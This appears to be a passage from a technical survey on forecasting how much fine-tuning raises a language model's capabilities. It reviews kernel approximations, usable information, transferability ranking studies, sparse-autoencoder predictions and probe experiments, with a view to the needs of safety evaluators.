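The theory was first developed for infinitely wide networks that start from random weights, whereas a pretrained language model has finite width and starts fine-tuning from trained weights. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to pretrained models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They proved that fine-tuning a very wide model will follow the kernel if a suitable prompt makes the task resemble the model's pretraining task. With such a prompt, the model can nearly do the task already, so its weights need to change very little.

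They then compared the kernel with real fine-tuning on 14 language tasks, using 16 or 64 training examples per class and RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words. The kernel did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks. With 16 examples per class, it classified 88.3% of film-review sentences correctly, against 89.0% for fine-tuning. It did much worse on TREC, a task of sorting questions into six types, where it scored 56.0% against 80.3% for fine-tuning.

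The most encouraging result for predicting elicitation gaps came from RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The pretrained model did little better than chance. With 64 examples per class, fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 68.9%, and the kernel, computed from the unchanged model, captured most of that gain, reaching 66.5%.

The failures are less encouraging because the kernel's result was too low in the worst cases, which would lead a safety evaluator to underestimate the model. Malladi and colleagues suspect that poor prompts were the cause. The TREC prompt was just a colon, which barely indicates the task. They also ran six tasks without prompts, and the kernel fell as much as 16 points behind fine-tuning, on a task where the gap was only 3 points with a prompt.

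Their standards for success were also fairly loose. The kernel counted as solving a task if it reached 90% of the fine-tuned performance. On QNLI, fine-tuning on 16 examples per class reached only 62%, so the kernel could pass with 56%, not far above guessing on a task with two possible answers. Only eight tasks consistently met the stricter conditions for "kernel behaviour", and even those conditions required the linear approximation to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, which is the elicitation gap.

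Later tests used larger models. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In Llama models with up to 8 billion weights, training changed the added matrices by less than 0.2% of the size of the whole model's weights. The linear approximation was off by less than 1% on models with up to 34 billion weights.

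Li and colleagues also used the approximation to forecast the loss after fine-tuning. They calculated each example's gradient once, compressed it to a few hundred numbers, and solved a small regression to estimate the fine-tuned weights. Their loss estimates were within 5% of the true values and took 105 times less computation. They reused the same gradients for many combinations of datasets, so an evaluator with one model and one task would probably save less computation. They tested only classification tasks.

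Cruder uses of gradients do not work nearly as well. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the average gradients of pairs of tasks and found a correlation below 0.2 with the loss after training on both. Their full method was accurate to within about 1%, but it started from a model they had already trained on all the tasks, so it is weaker evidence about a model that has not been fine-tuned.

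Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned two 8-billion-weight models to judge the sentiment of financial texts and tested whether the kernel stayed fixed. Its cosine similarity to its starting value stayed above 0.99, where 1 would mean that nothing but its overall size could have changed. But by the bound they prove, a similarity of 0.99 still allows a deviation at each moment of up to about 14% of the largest change the original kernel could produce.

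Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried to predict results with a single number, the kernel's condition number. This is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, with a small constant added to both, and a high value means that training learns some patterns much more slowly than others. They calculated it from 32 examples per dataset and then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA:

| Dataset | Task | Condition number before training | Accuracy after training |
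|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 2,320 | 73.25% |
| SST-2 | Is the film-review sentence positive? | 451 | 83.60% |
| Yelp | Is the business review positive? | 39 | 88.23% |
| IMDb | Is the film review positive? | 9.6 | 89.49% |

The order is perfect, but it is based on only four datasets. When the researchers varied which weights they trained on CoLA, the condition number ranged from 2,320 to 11,618 while accuracy stayed between 73.15% and 73.44%. They argue that condition numbers are comparable only when the type and number of trained weights are the same.

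A more basic problem is that this kernel uses the inputs but not the labels. The condition number would therefore be the same for two questions about the same texts, even if one were easy to learn and the other impossible.

### Where training changes the features

A measure called kernel alignment does use the labels. If y is a list of labels, coded as 1 and −1, it is

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

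Alignment is high when examples with the same label have similar gradients and examples with different labels do not. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that language models learn well-aligned mathematics problems easily and poorly aligned ones slowly. To learn the poorly aligned problems efficiently, a model has to change its features, so the kernel no longer stays fixed.

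Nguyen and colleagues also checked the linear approximation on six released reasoning models. They measured how far its next-token predictions differed from the real model's using KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.125 for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. It was 12.7 and 17.9 for the two models from large supervised runs, so the approximation was useless for them.

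Whether the approximation holds probably depends more on the size and purpose of the training than on whether the training is supervised or uses reinforcement learning. The approximation held well in the supervised runs by Li and colleagues, and the two failures come from runs that turned a base model into a reasoning model. This is a concern for safety forecasts, because a determined attacker may have a large budget.

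The close match for reinforcement learning is also not yet a forecast, because Nguyen and colleagues put the final weights into the linear formula, and an evaluator would not have those. The kernel formula for the end result needs a fixed set of correct answers, but in reinforcement learning the model produces new training material during training.

The linear approximation also weakened when training taught the model something new. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, only on hard mathematics problems. As they extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model gradually solved more of the problems it had never solved before training, but it got worse at easy problems and the approximation began to break down. The kernel view therefore seems better suited to elicitation than to teaching, and a forecast based on it could miss abilities that appear only after long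 training.

Larger models may be easier to predict. In experiments with CLIP, a family of models that link images and text, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning always beat a linearised version, but the gap shrank as the models grew. The paper attributes this to larger models staying closer to the kernel approximation.

### Usable information

A representation often trivially contains the information a task needs. If someone could reconstruct the whole prompt from a model's activations, those activations would contain everything the prompt does. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that if the reader of a representation may use any function, two representations are equally useful whenever each can be converted into the other without loss.

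What differs is how easily a limited reader can use the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea precise. Choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information that X gives about a label Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve when it sees X. Both are in bits if the logarithms are base 2. For a yes-or-no label with equally common answers, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best probe predicts the label perfectly, H_V(Y | X) is 0 and the usable information is 1 bit. If the best probe can only guess, H_V(Y | X) is also 1 bit and the usable information is zero.

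In ordinary information theory, processing data cannot add information about a label, but Xu and colleagues showed that computation can create usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of encrypted text. Decrypting it adds no information in the ordinary sense, since the encrypted text already determines the message, but it makes the message available to readers that could not break the code. A network's layers may do something similar. *Data Checklist* (2024) observes that a learned feature only makes existing information easier to use.

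The choice of V is therefore the central decision. Linear probes are one family, but elicitable capability depends on a much larger one, the models that someone can reach by fine-tuning within a given budget. An evaluator could use a more powerful probe to approximate this larger family, but the probe may learn the task from the labelled examples by itself, and its accuracy would then reveal little about the model. Description length, a related measure, also counts the effort needed to train the predictor.

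### An ability that a linear probe misses

Suppose a representation consists of two bits, a and b, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe can read either bit perfectly. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1:

| a | b | Exclusive-or | a + b | Output of small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
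| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A linear probe trained on these cases ends up with both weights at zero. Raising the weight on a would help when b is 0 and hurt equally when b is 1, and the same applies to the weight on b. The probe gives each answer a probability of 50% and scores 50%, so the linearly usable information is zero bits. (A straight line drawn by hand could get three of the four cases right, but the usual training, which minimises log loss, does not choose it.)

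A network with two hidden units scores 100% on the same frozen representation. The first unit computes max(0, a + b), the second computes max(0, a + b − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. When both bits are 1, the output is 2 − 2 = 0, and the table shows the results for the other inputs.

Real tasks can have this form. A model might represent whether each of two statements is true, while the task is to decide whether they have the same truth value. A probe for whether they match would fail even though the model represents both truth values, and a little fine-tuning of the layers that combine them might be enough for the model to do the task.

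### A label that the model never uses

Probes can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose the last layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the model's output is 3h₁ + 0h₂. If h₂ equals the label, a probe can put all its weight on h₂ and score 100%, even though h₂ has no effect on the model's output.

Whether this misleads a forecaster depends on the task. If the task is to state the label, fine-tuning only has to change the zero to another number, so the probe has correctly found something easy to unlock. If the task is to write a plan or carry out an attack in which the label matters, the model must also learn how to use the label. Similarly, a model that recognises faulty laboratory protocols may be unable to write a working one.

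### Models that a score cannot tell apart

Even a well-chosen score has a limit that better calibration cannot remove. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, proved this for predictions based on current test scores. Take two checkpoints, meaning saved versions of models, with the same current scores. A predictor that sees only those scores has to make the same forecast for both. If r and r′ are their actual responses to the same training, then

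larger of the two errors ≥ ½ ‖r − r′‖

Suppose two checkpoints both score 30% now, and the same training would raise one by 5 points and the other by 45. A forecast based only on current scores must be the same for both. Forecasting a gain of 25 points gives the smallest worst-case error, 20 points for each checkpoint. Any other forecast is wrong by more than 20 for at least one of them. In general, the two errors must add up to at least the difference between the two gains, so at least one error is half that difference or more. Current scores therefore allow perfect prediction only if all checkpoints with equal scores respond to training in the same way.

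This argument applies to any score. If two models have the same LogME or probe accuracy but respond differently to training, any forecast based on that score alone is subject to the same minimum error. Combining several scores helps only if at least one of them differs between the two models.

A tiny network shows how a representation score can fail in this way. It multiplies its input x by a hidden weight w and then by an output weight v. In network A both weights are 1, and in network B w is 10 and v is 0.1. Both networks output x, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Their kernels are (v² + w²) · x · x′, which is 2xx′ for A and about 100xx′ for B, so the same small training step changes B's output about fifty times as much as A's. B's hidden activations are ten times as large as A's, but cosine-based nearest-neighbour scores and the H-score don't depend on overall scale, so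 each score is the same for both networks.

A higher learning rate would let A catch up, but other differences remain however long training continues. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses simple two-layer networks that learn the same function in pretraining. The relative size of the two layers' initial weights does not affect that function, but it does affect the hidden representation, which in turn affects what the network learns from a limited set of fine-tuning examples.

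In that case, a score based on a detailed enough measurement of the representation could distinguish the networks. But Anguita and colleagues also found that the result depends on how large the new output weights are when fine-tuning begins. Whoever does the fine-tuning chooses that size, so even with a complete record of the frozen representation, we could not predict the outcome without knowing the training method.

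The theorem does not establish how often models with equal scores respond very differently. If they rarely do, the minimum error will usually be small. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to measure the response directly with short training runs.

### Small errors in long tasks

A probe typically predicts one label, while many dangerous tasks involve a long series of steps. If a task needs n steps, each succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the attempt, the chance of success is pⁿ. For 20 steps:

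| Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 95% to 99% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it more than doubles the chance of finishing a 20-step task. Forecast errors grow in the same way. If an evaluator predicts 97% per step and could be off by two points in either direction, the forecast for the whole task ranges from 36% to 82%.

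The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the model cannot recover, but real agents often violate both assumptions. If a model detects every failed step and can retry it once with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and its chance of finishing rises from 36% to 95%. If all the failures fall in the same 5% of attempts at the task, the chance of finishing is also 95%, even without retries. A forecast for a long task therefore has to cover how errors cluster and whether the model can correct them, as well as its accuracy at each step.

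## Ranking studies across collections of models

Ranking studies give indirect evidence of how often models with similar scores respond differently to fine-tuning, which theory does not establish. Researchers take a set of pretrained models, compute a transferability score for each one on some task, and fine-tune them all on that task. They then compare the ranking by score with the ranking by performance after fine-tuning. Most studies report a weighted form of Kendall's tau, in which mistakes about the best models count for more. Without the weighting, a tau of 0.6 means that the score puts 80% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

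### Final accuracy and improvement

Sorkhei and colleagues compared their nearest-neighbour score with 23 existing scores in over 42,000 image classification experiments, covering 16 datasets and 11 network architectures.

Their main experiment ranked tasks rather than models. They pretrained a network on one of four datasets, fine-tuned it separately on 12 tasks, and checked whether a score could predict which tasks the network would do best on. A safety evaluator has a similar problem when deciding which dangerous abilities to test in a single model. In another experiment, they pretrained all 11 designs on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures, and ranked the designs on each task.

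In both experiments they tried to predict two things. One was the final accuracy. The other was the gain from pretraining, meaning the improvement over the same network trained on the task from random weights. To predict the gain, they computed each score for the untrained network too and compared the two values. The average correlations for some of the scores were:

| Score | Tasks, by final accuracy | Tasks, by gain | Designs, by final accuracy | Designs, by gain |
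|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| N-LEEP | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| LEEP | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| LogME | −0.47 | −0.13 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| H-score | −0.43 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The nearest-neighbour score was the only one of the 24 that stayed positive in every experiment. LogME did worse than guessing when it ranked tasks, but it reached 0.63 when the categories stayed the same and only the picture style changed, for instance from photographs to sketches.

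Sorkhei and colleagues found that a simple baseline ranked tasks by final accuracy nearly as well as the best scores did. The baseline ordered tasks by their number of classes, fewest first, and reached a correlation of 0.55 without using any model. The best score, GBC, which measures how much the classes overlap in the frozen features, reached 0.67. Much of what the scores predicted may therefore have been task difficulty.

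A measure's success at predicting final accuracy was also a poor guide to its success at predicting improvement. N-LEEP was the best at ranking network designs by final accuracy, but slightly worse than chance at ranking them by improvement. Negative conditional entropy, LEEP's predecessor, scored 0.45 for final accuracy and −0.47 for improvement.

The nearest-neighbour score's 0.90 looks impressive, but this gain is the benefit of transfer and not the elicitation gap.

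### Different pretraining data and fine-tuning methods

Scores that work in one setup often do much worse in another. Kazemi and colleagues tested this with 11 image networks trained with labels and 10 trained without them. For networks trained with labels on ImageNet, the best score was ETran, which combines a measure of class separation with a check on whether the new pictures resemble those the network was trained on. Its average correlation was 0.56, but this fell to 0.14 for networks pretrained on CIFAR-100, a much smaller set of pictures. LogME fell from 0.53 to 0.26. Their own label-free method, which measures how far a model's weights move in a short training run, started lower but fell less, from 0.46 to 0.33.

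These averages also hide large differences between tasks. With ImageNet networks, ETran's correlation was 0.90 on CIFAR-100 and −0.09 on pictures of aircraft. An evaluator who checked the score only on CIFAR-100 would not have learned that it failed on aircraft.

Khoba, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Perturbation*, changed the fine-tuning method instead. They took the usual ImageNet networks and 11 tasks, and trained either all the weights, only the last block of layers and the output layer, or only the output layer. The average correlation of five scores fell from 0.59 with full fine-tuning to 0.47 when only the last block and the output layer changed:

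| Score | All weights | Last block and output layer | Output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-LEEP | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| LogME | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GBC | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| SFDA | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| NCTI | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

(NCTI measures how close the features are to the tidy arrangement that networks tend to reach at the end of training.)

The last column is surprising because training only the output layer leaves the features frozen, so scores computed from frozen features should do best there. LogME in particular assumes a linear model on top of those features, yet its correlation halved. A language study described below found the opposite pattern for LogME, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

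Khoba and colleagues improved the scores by making the frozen features harder to classify before scoring them. They pushed the examples of each class away from the class average and moved the classes closer together. A model whose features still separate the classes afterward gets a higher score. The average correlation rose to 0.71 for full fine-tuning and 0.60 for the last block, so a difference between the two remained.

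They did not apply this treatment to networks pretrained without labels, because those networks arrange their features differently. On those networks, the ordinary LogME score had a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.54 on networks trained with labels. This is a concern for language models, which are pretrained mostly on plain text without human labels.

For a safety evaluator, the dependence on the fine-tuning method is the more serious problem. Unlike an engineer, who knows how they will train the model they choose, an evaluator has to anticipate which methods other people will use. A score that worked for full fine-tuning may not work for a cheaper method that an attacker prefers.

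### A fixed order that beats the scores

Even the better correlations may owe little to the quality of the scores. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) examines the benchmark behind many of the published results. (SITE stands for source-independent transferability estimation, which covers scores that do not need the model's pretraining data.) Seven of the benchmark's 11 ImageNet networks are different sizes of two designs, ResNet and DenseNet. The largest ResNet came first on eight of ten datasets.

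Singh and colleagues ranked the 11 networks once, mainly by size, and used that ranking for every task. This fixed ranking had an average correlation of 0.91 with the fine-tuned results on six datasets. The best transferability score, LogME, averaged 0.57. No score beat the fixed ranking on any of the six datasets, although the H-score tied with it on one.

The comparison somewhat favors Singh and colleagues' order, because they designed it to exploit a pattern they had already seen in the results. But it shows that a method can do very well on this benchmark without any information about the task. When they removed the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, leaving one network per family, every score fell below 0.6 on all but two of the datasets.

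A system can also rank models well from public records, without using any activations. *ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) was trained on 1.62 million published results covering 47,000 models. It ranks models for a new dataset using their names, descriptions, sizes and families, along with a description of the dataset, without running them on the data. It outperformed methods that run every candidate. The published results include both fine-tuned models and models tested as they stand, so they don't isolate how well the system predicts fine-tuning. Still, researchers who want to show that a representation score adds something should compare it with a forecast from size and past results.

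*Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget et al., 2026) removed model size from the comparison by using ResNet-18 for every candidate. The candidates differed only in their pretraining data, which ranged from ImageNet to X-rays and pictures of blood cells. The study tested seven scores, including LogME, LEEP and the H-score, on eight medical datasets and found low agreement between the scores' rankings and the candidates' order after fine-tuning.

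They also computed the scores on random subsets of each dataset, from 5% to 75% of the training examples, keeping the class proportions the same. Small changes in the examples changed how the scores ranked the networks. The ranking by fine-tuned performance also depended on whether they measured accuracy or AUROC, which is better suited to rare classes. Some of the low agreement between the two rankings may therefore come from instability in the fine-tuned ranking itself. Networks of the same design can perform so similarly after fine-tuning that their order means little.

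According to Claßen and colleagues, an earlier study by Agostinelli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 715,000 variations of the experimental setup. Small changes to the models, datasets or measures could change which score looked best.

Results can differ even when the setup is nearly the same. On the same six datasets and almost the same networks, Singh and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.01 for GBC, while Khoba and colleagues found 0.60. The difference probably comes from some detail of how each group computed the score. An evaluator could not take either figure as the accuracy of GBC.

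### Studies of language models

Most of the ranking studies on language models are older. In *Evidence > Intuition* (2022), Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used LogME to rank seven models on ten tasks, such as judging the sentiment of tweets and finding personal details in job advertisements. They trained either the whole model or only a small new network on top of the frozen model, and tried two ways of summarising the activations for a text.

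LogME's scores correlated positively with the results in 30 of the 32 comparisons. In 20 of them the weighted tau was above 0.41, which means the model with the higher score was the better choice roughly 71% of the time or more. That is useful for someone picking a model, but many choices would still be wrong.

The predictions were generally worse when the whole model was trained. Bassignana and colleagues attribute this to the way representations change during training, which they consider inevitable unless the original model is already close to a good solution for the task.

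They also asked 12 language-processing specialists to rank the models. The correlations between the specialists' rankings and the results ranged from −0.54 to 1.00, compared with −0.20 to 1.00 for LogME, and were negative three times as often. LogME therefore beat expert intuition, but they did not compare it with a fixed order like the one that did so well on images.

*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) is unusual because it forecasts fine-tuned accuracy itself, not just how the models rank. The researchers trained probes for seven simple properties of a sentence, such as whether it is in the past or present tense, on each of the 12 layers of 25 models. They then used linear regression to forecast accuracy on each of six GLUE tasks from the probes' accuracies. As a baseline, they ran the same kind of regression on random numbers. With only three probes per task, the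 paper reports errors 40% to 80% smaller than the baseline's.

The figure is probably too optimistic. The researchers tried every combination of three from 84 probe results, more than 95,000 in all, and reported the best one for each task. With only 25 models, some combinations would fit well by luck. When they used the 12 probes for a single property without searching, the average reduction was around 40%, and on RTE the probes for one property made the forecast about 20% worse than random numbers did. Also, 20 of the 25 models were copies that the researchers had deliberately damaged by training them on scrambled text. The probes may partly have detected this damage, which is easier than telling undamaged models apart.

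One attraction of this approach for dangerous capabilities is that the probes use only harmless sentences. But fitting the regression requires models already fine-tuned on the target task, so for a biological weapons task, an evaluator would have to build a collection of dangerous models before making the first forecast.

In their 2023 survey, Bai and colleagues compared many more scores, but on only six models, all versions of BERT or RoBERTa. The scores' average Spearman correlations over eight GLUE tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.67. The best was PARC, which checks whether examples with similar features also have similar labels. LogME reached 0.62 and the corrected H-score for small samples 0.60. The nearest-neighbour score, which did well on images, reached only 0.41, behind eight other methods. With six models, swapping one or two pairs in a ranking can change the correlation considerably,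 so the differences among the top scores are weak evidence of which is best.

Bai and colleagues also computed the scores from smaller shares of the data. The overall ranking held up fairly well for LogME and the corrected H-score, but almost all the scores became clearly worse at identifying the best model. Evaluators would face a similar limitation, because they would usually have few examples of a dangerous task.

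The strongest correlations come from Garbas and colleagues, who fine-tuned 20 language models on six tasks. Three of the tasks were to classify whole texts, and three were to find names and other specific items in them. Averaging all the layers, which raised the H-score's correlation so much, helped the other three scores too. (These figures are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.)

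| Score | Last layer | Average of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Linear probe | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| LogME | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| H-score | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The most informative layer varied with the model and the task. Some models, such as ELECTRA, looked poor at finding names when judged by their last layer, although earlier layers contained the necessary information. Garbas and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can use this information because each layer passes on its input along with its own output, so training can reduce the influence of layers that interfere. A score based only on the last layer would miss these abilities, which are the ones an evaluator wants to find.

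These results are encouraging, but the 20 models differ in size and general quality, as the image networks did, so some of the 0.88 could come from recognising models that are generally good. Garbas and colleagues compared the scores with each other but did not test a fixed ranking of the models.

### From an order to a gap

As on the aircraft pictures described earlier, LogME can rank language models perfectly and still reveal little about how accurate they will be. Singh and colleagues reprint the original LogME results for four language models on RTE, where the weighted tau was 1.00:

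| Model | LogME | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | −0.709 | 78.7% |
| Distilled RoBERTa | −0.723 | 67.9% |
| Distilled BERT, cased | −0.725 | 60.6% |
| Distilled BERT, uncased | −0.725 | 59.9% |

Distilled models are smaller copies trained to imitate the original. Between the first two models, LogME differs by 0.014 and accuracy by 10.8 points. Between the second and third, LogME differs by only 0.002, but accuracy differs by 7.3 points. On a set of pet pictures, Singh and colleagues found that the same LogME difference of 0.09 accompanied an accuracy difference of 0.5 points in one case and 2.5 points in another.

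Most of these experiments also have no meaningful starting score. An image network pretrained on ImageNet cannot name aircraft models until someone gives it a new output layer. If we count its starting score as chance, every candidate starts with the same score, so ranking candidates by final accuracy also ranks them by gain. Chatbots can attempt a task before any fine-tuning, and their starting scores differ. Ranking them by final accuracy can then give a different order from ranking them by gain, as in the earlier example of models A, B and C, so a high correlation in a ranking study does not imply a high correlation with elicitation gaps.

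The studies are also limited in their tasks and models. Nearly all the tasks involve choosing a label from a fixed list, while many dangerous tasks require long answers or a series of actions. The models are tiny by 2026 standards. BERT-base, a typical candidate in the language studies, has about 110 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the larger version of gpt-oss. The studies provide no evidence on whether larger models are easier or harder to predict.

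Correlations also treat all ordering mistakes alike, except that they give more weight to the top of the list. An engineer who overrates a model wastes some computing time, and one who underrates a model settles for a slightly worse choice. Underrating is much worse for a safety evaluator, because it could lead to the release of a dangerous model. A score could order 80% of pairs correctly and still place the one model with a large hidden ability near the bottom.

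## Predicting how far one language model will change

Few studies go beyond ranking and use a language model's internal features to predict how much that model would change with further training. In the most direct attempt, *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicted how far fine-tuning a model on one subject would shift its scores in other subjects.

### A score built on sparse autoencoders

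A single activation in a language model rarely has a single meaning. The same number might rise for algebra, French verbs and error messages. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable concept. If z is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

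h = ReLU(Wz − b)

ẑ = Vh + c

Here h is the list of features, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line computes ẑ, an approximation of the original activations z, from the features. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make ẑ close to z. It also penalizes the total activity in h, which pushes most features to zero. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about 7 billion weights, the autoencoder had 28,672 features for one layer.

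Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned this model on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and compared its features before and after. 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change. Switching off the most-changed features quickly ruined the model's ability to do mathematics, while switching off randomly chosen ones did little harm.

The first step of their method is to find these features before any fine-tuning. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. The researchers therefore put two worked LIMO solutions in front of a new problem and measured how much each feature changed:

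shift of feature j = average of (hⱼ(problem) − hⱼ(worked solutions and problem))²

Of the 100 features with the largest shifts, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed the most. Two random sets of 100 features would share fewer than one on average, so the shifts predicted the changes far better than chance. The same procedure applied to the raw activations gave a much smaller overlap.

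The second step measures how active the 100 features are in another domain:

score(domain) = average over the domain's questions of Σⱼ hⱼ(question)

An invented case with three features, of which the method keeps two, shows how this works:

| Feature | Shift from worked solutions | Activity in engineering | Activity in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Checking a result | 6 | 2 | 1 |
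| Court procedure | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The first two features shift the most. Their activity adds up to 6 in engineering and 1 in law, so the method predicts that training on mathematics will change the engineering score more than the law score. A second version of the predictive score replaces activity with how much the selected features change when five worked answers from the same domain as the question come before it.

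Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on LIMO and compared both versions with the size of the change in each domain of MMLU-Pro, an exam covering 14 subject areas:

| Model | Correlation, activity version | Correlation, worked-answer version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The worked-answer version also reached 0.77 when they trained Qwen on programming problems and 0.71 when they trained it on conversations about mental health.

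Another experiment suggests that the predicted features matter for the trained skill. The researchers froze Qwen and trained only small added layers that took 3,000 selected features as input at each of five points in the network. Accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 74.7% to 76.9% with the predicted features and fell to 74.0% with random ones. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.3%, so the layers using the predicted features achieved about a third of its gain.

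### How much the correlations support

That rise from 74.7% to 81.3% is the elicitation gap for mathematics with this training set. The correlations concern only the side effects of mathematics training on other subjects, so they do not cover this gap. An evaluator worried about biology would want to know how much training on biology improves performance in biology. Testing whether the score predicts such gains would require fine-tuning a model separately on many tasks and checking whether the score tracks the gain on each one.

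The score also predicts only the size of a change, not whether it is a gain or a loss. Most of the changes were losses. Llama got worse in all 14 domains, by as much as 12% in engineering. Gemma improved only in mathematics, by 1.4%, and Qwen's largest gain was 1.5%, in biology. The correlations are therefore mostly evidence that the score can predict losses. Zhang and colleagues use it to decide which subjects need extra training data to protect them. A safety evaluator could not tell from a high score whether a model would become more dangerous or less capable.

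The correlations are probably stronger than they would be across all 14 domains, because the researchers evaluated the score only on the domains that fine-tuning had changed the most or the least. This leaves out the middle of the range, where domains are hardest to tell apart. It also leaves at most eight points per model, so a single extreme point can dominate the correlation. In Gemma, for example, engineering fell by 9.3%, while the next-largest fall was 3.7%.

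Simpler uses of the activations did much worse. A probe trained to predict the changes directly from Qwen's activations had a correlation of 0.03 with the real changes, and a probe trained on autoencoder features had a correlation of 0.08. The similarity between a domain's representations and those of the training problems had a correlation of only 0.11. The probes had few domains to learn from, so their failure does not show that every probe would fail. But it suggests that a forecaster has to estimate what training will alter, as well as what the model represents now.

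The method failed for reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common form of it, the score correlated only weakly with the changes. Worked solutions in the prompt give a preview of supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, which do not exist before training. The predicted features overlapped much less with those that changed than they had for supervised fine-tuning. The correlation became strong again when the researchers supplied the features that had changed the most, but an evaluator would need the trained model to find them.

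Reinforcement learning may also leave less internal change to predict. Tsatsos (2026) compared models with their trained successors in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Activations in the available reinforcement-learning checkpoints had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the original model, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for models fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. In the latter models and in ordinary chat versions, fine-tuning had also rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 17 to 35 degrees, but probes trained on the original models still worked about as well on their successors.

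The autoencoder score is practical for dangerous capabilities partly because it needs only a couple of worked solutions from the training task. But it also requires a sparse autoencoder for the model, which someone has to train if none exists.

### Probe accuracy and gains on puzzle cubes

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, studied gains on the trained task itself, which are closer to an elicitation gap. They trained small models from scratch to solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's Cubes. Each model received the colours of a scrambled cube and had to write a sequence of moves that solved it.

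Training had three stages. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves. Supervised fine-tuning on the shortest solutions then taught it to choose moves, and reinforcement learning rewarded attempts that solved the cube. The researchers kept the last two stages the same and varied only the amount of pretraining, which gave 41 models for each cube size. They used linear probes to measure how well each model tracked the colours of the squares, and compared probe accuracy with the gain from reinforcement learning:

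| Models included | Correlation with gain, smaller cube | Correlation with gain, larger cube |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Without the seven with the lowest probe accuracy | 0.94 | 0.84 |

On the larger cube, the probes predicted accuracy after reinforcement learning with a correlation of 0.98, but they were much worse at predicting the gain in accuracy.

The weakest models made the relationship between probe accuracy and improvement less clear, for a different reason on each cube. On the smaller cube they hardly ever found a solution, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found something similar in small language models, some of which had mastered every separate skill in a task but did not improve because they never produced a complete solution. On the larger cube, the weakest models already solved 12% to 24% of the test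 cubes and had more room to improve. They gained 5.6 points on average, more than some models with better probe accuracy. Leaving out the weakest models makes the relationship clearer, but an evaluator could not leave them out, since a forecast may matter most for a model that scores badly now.

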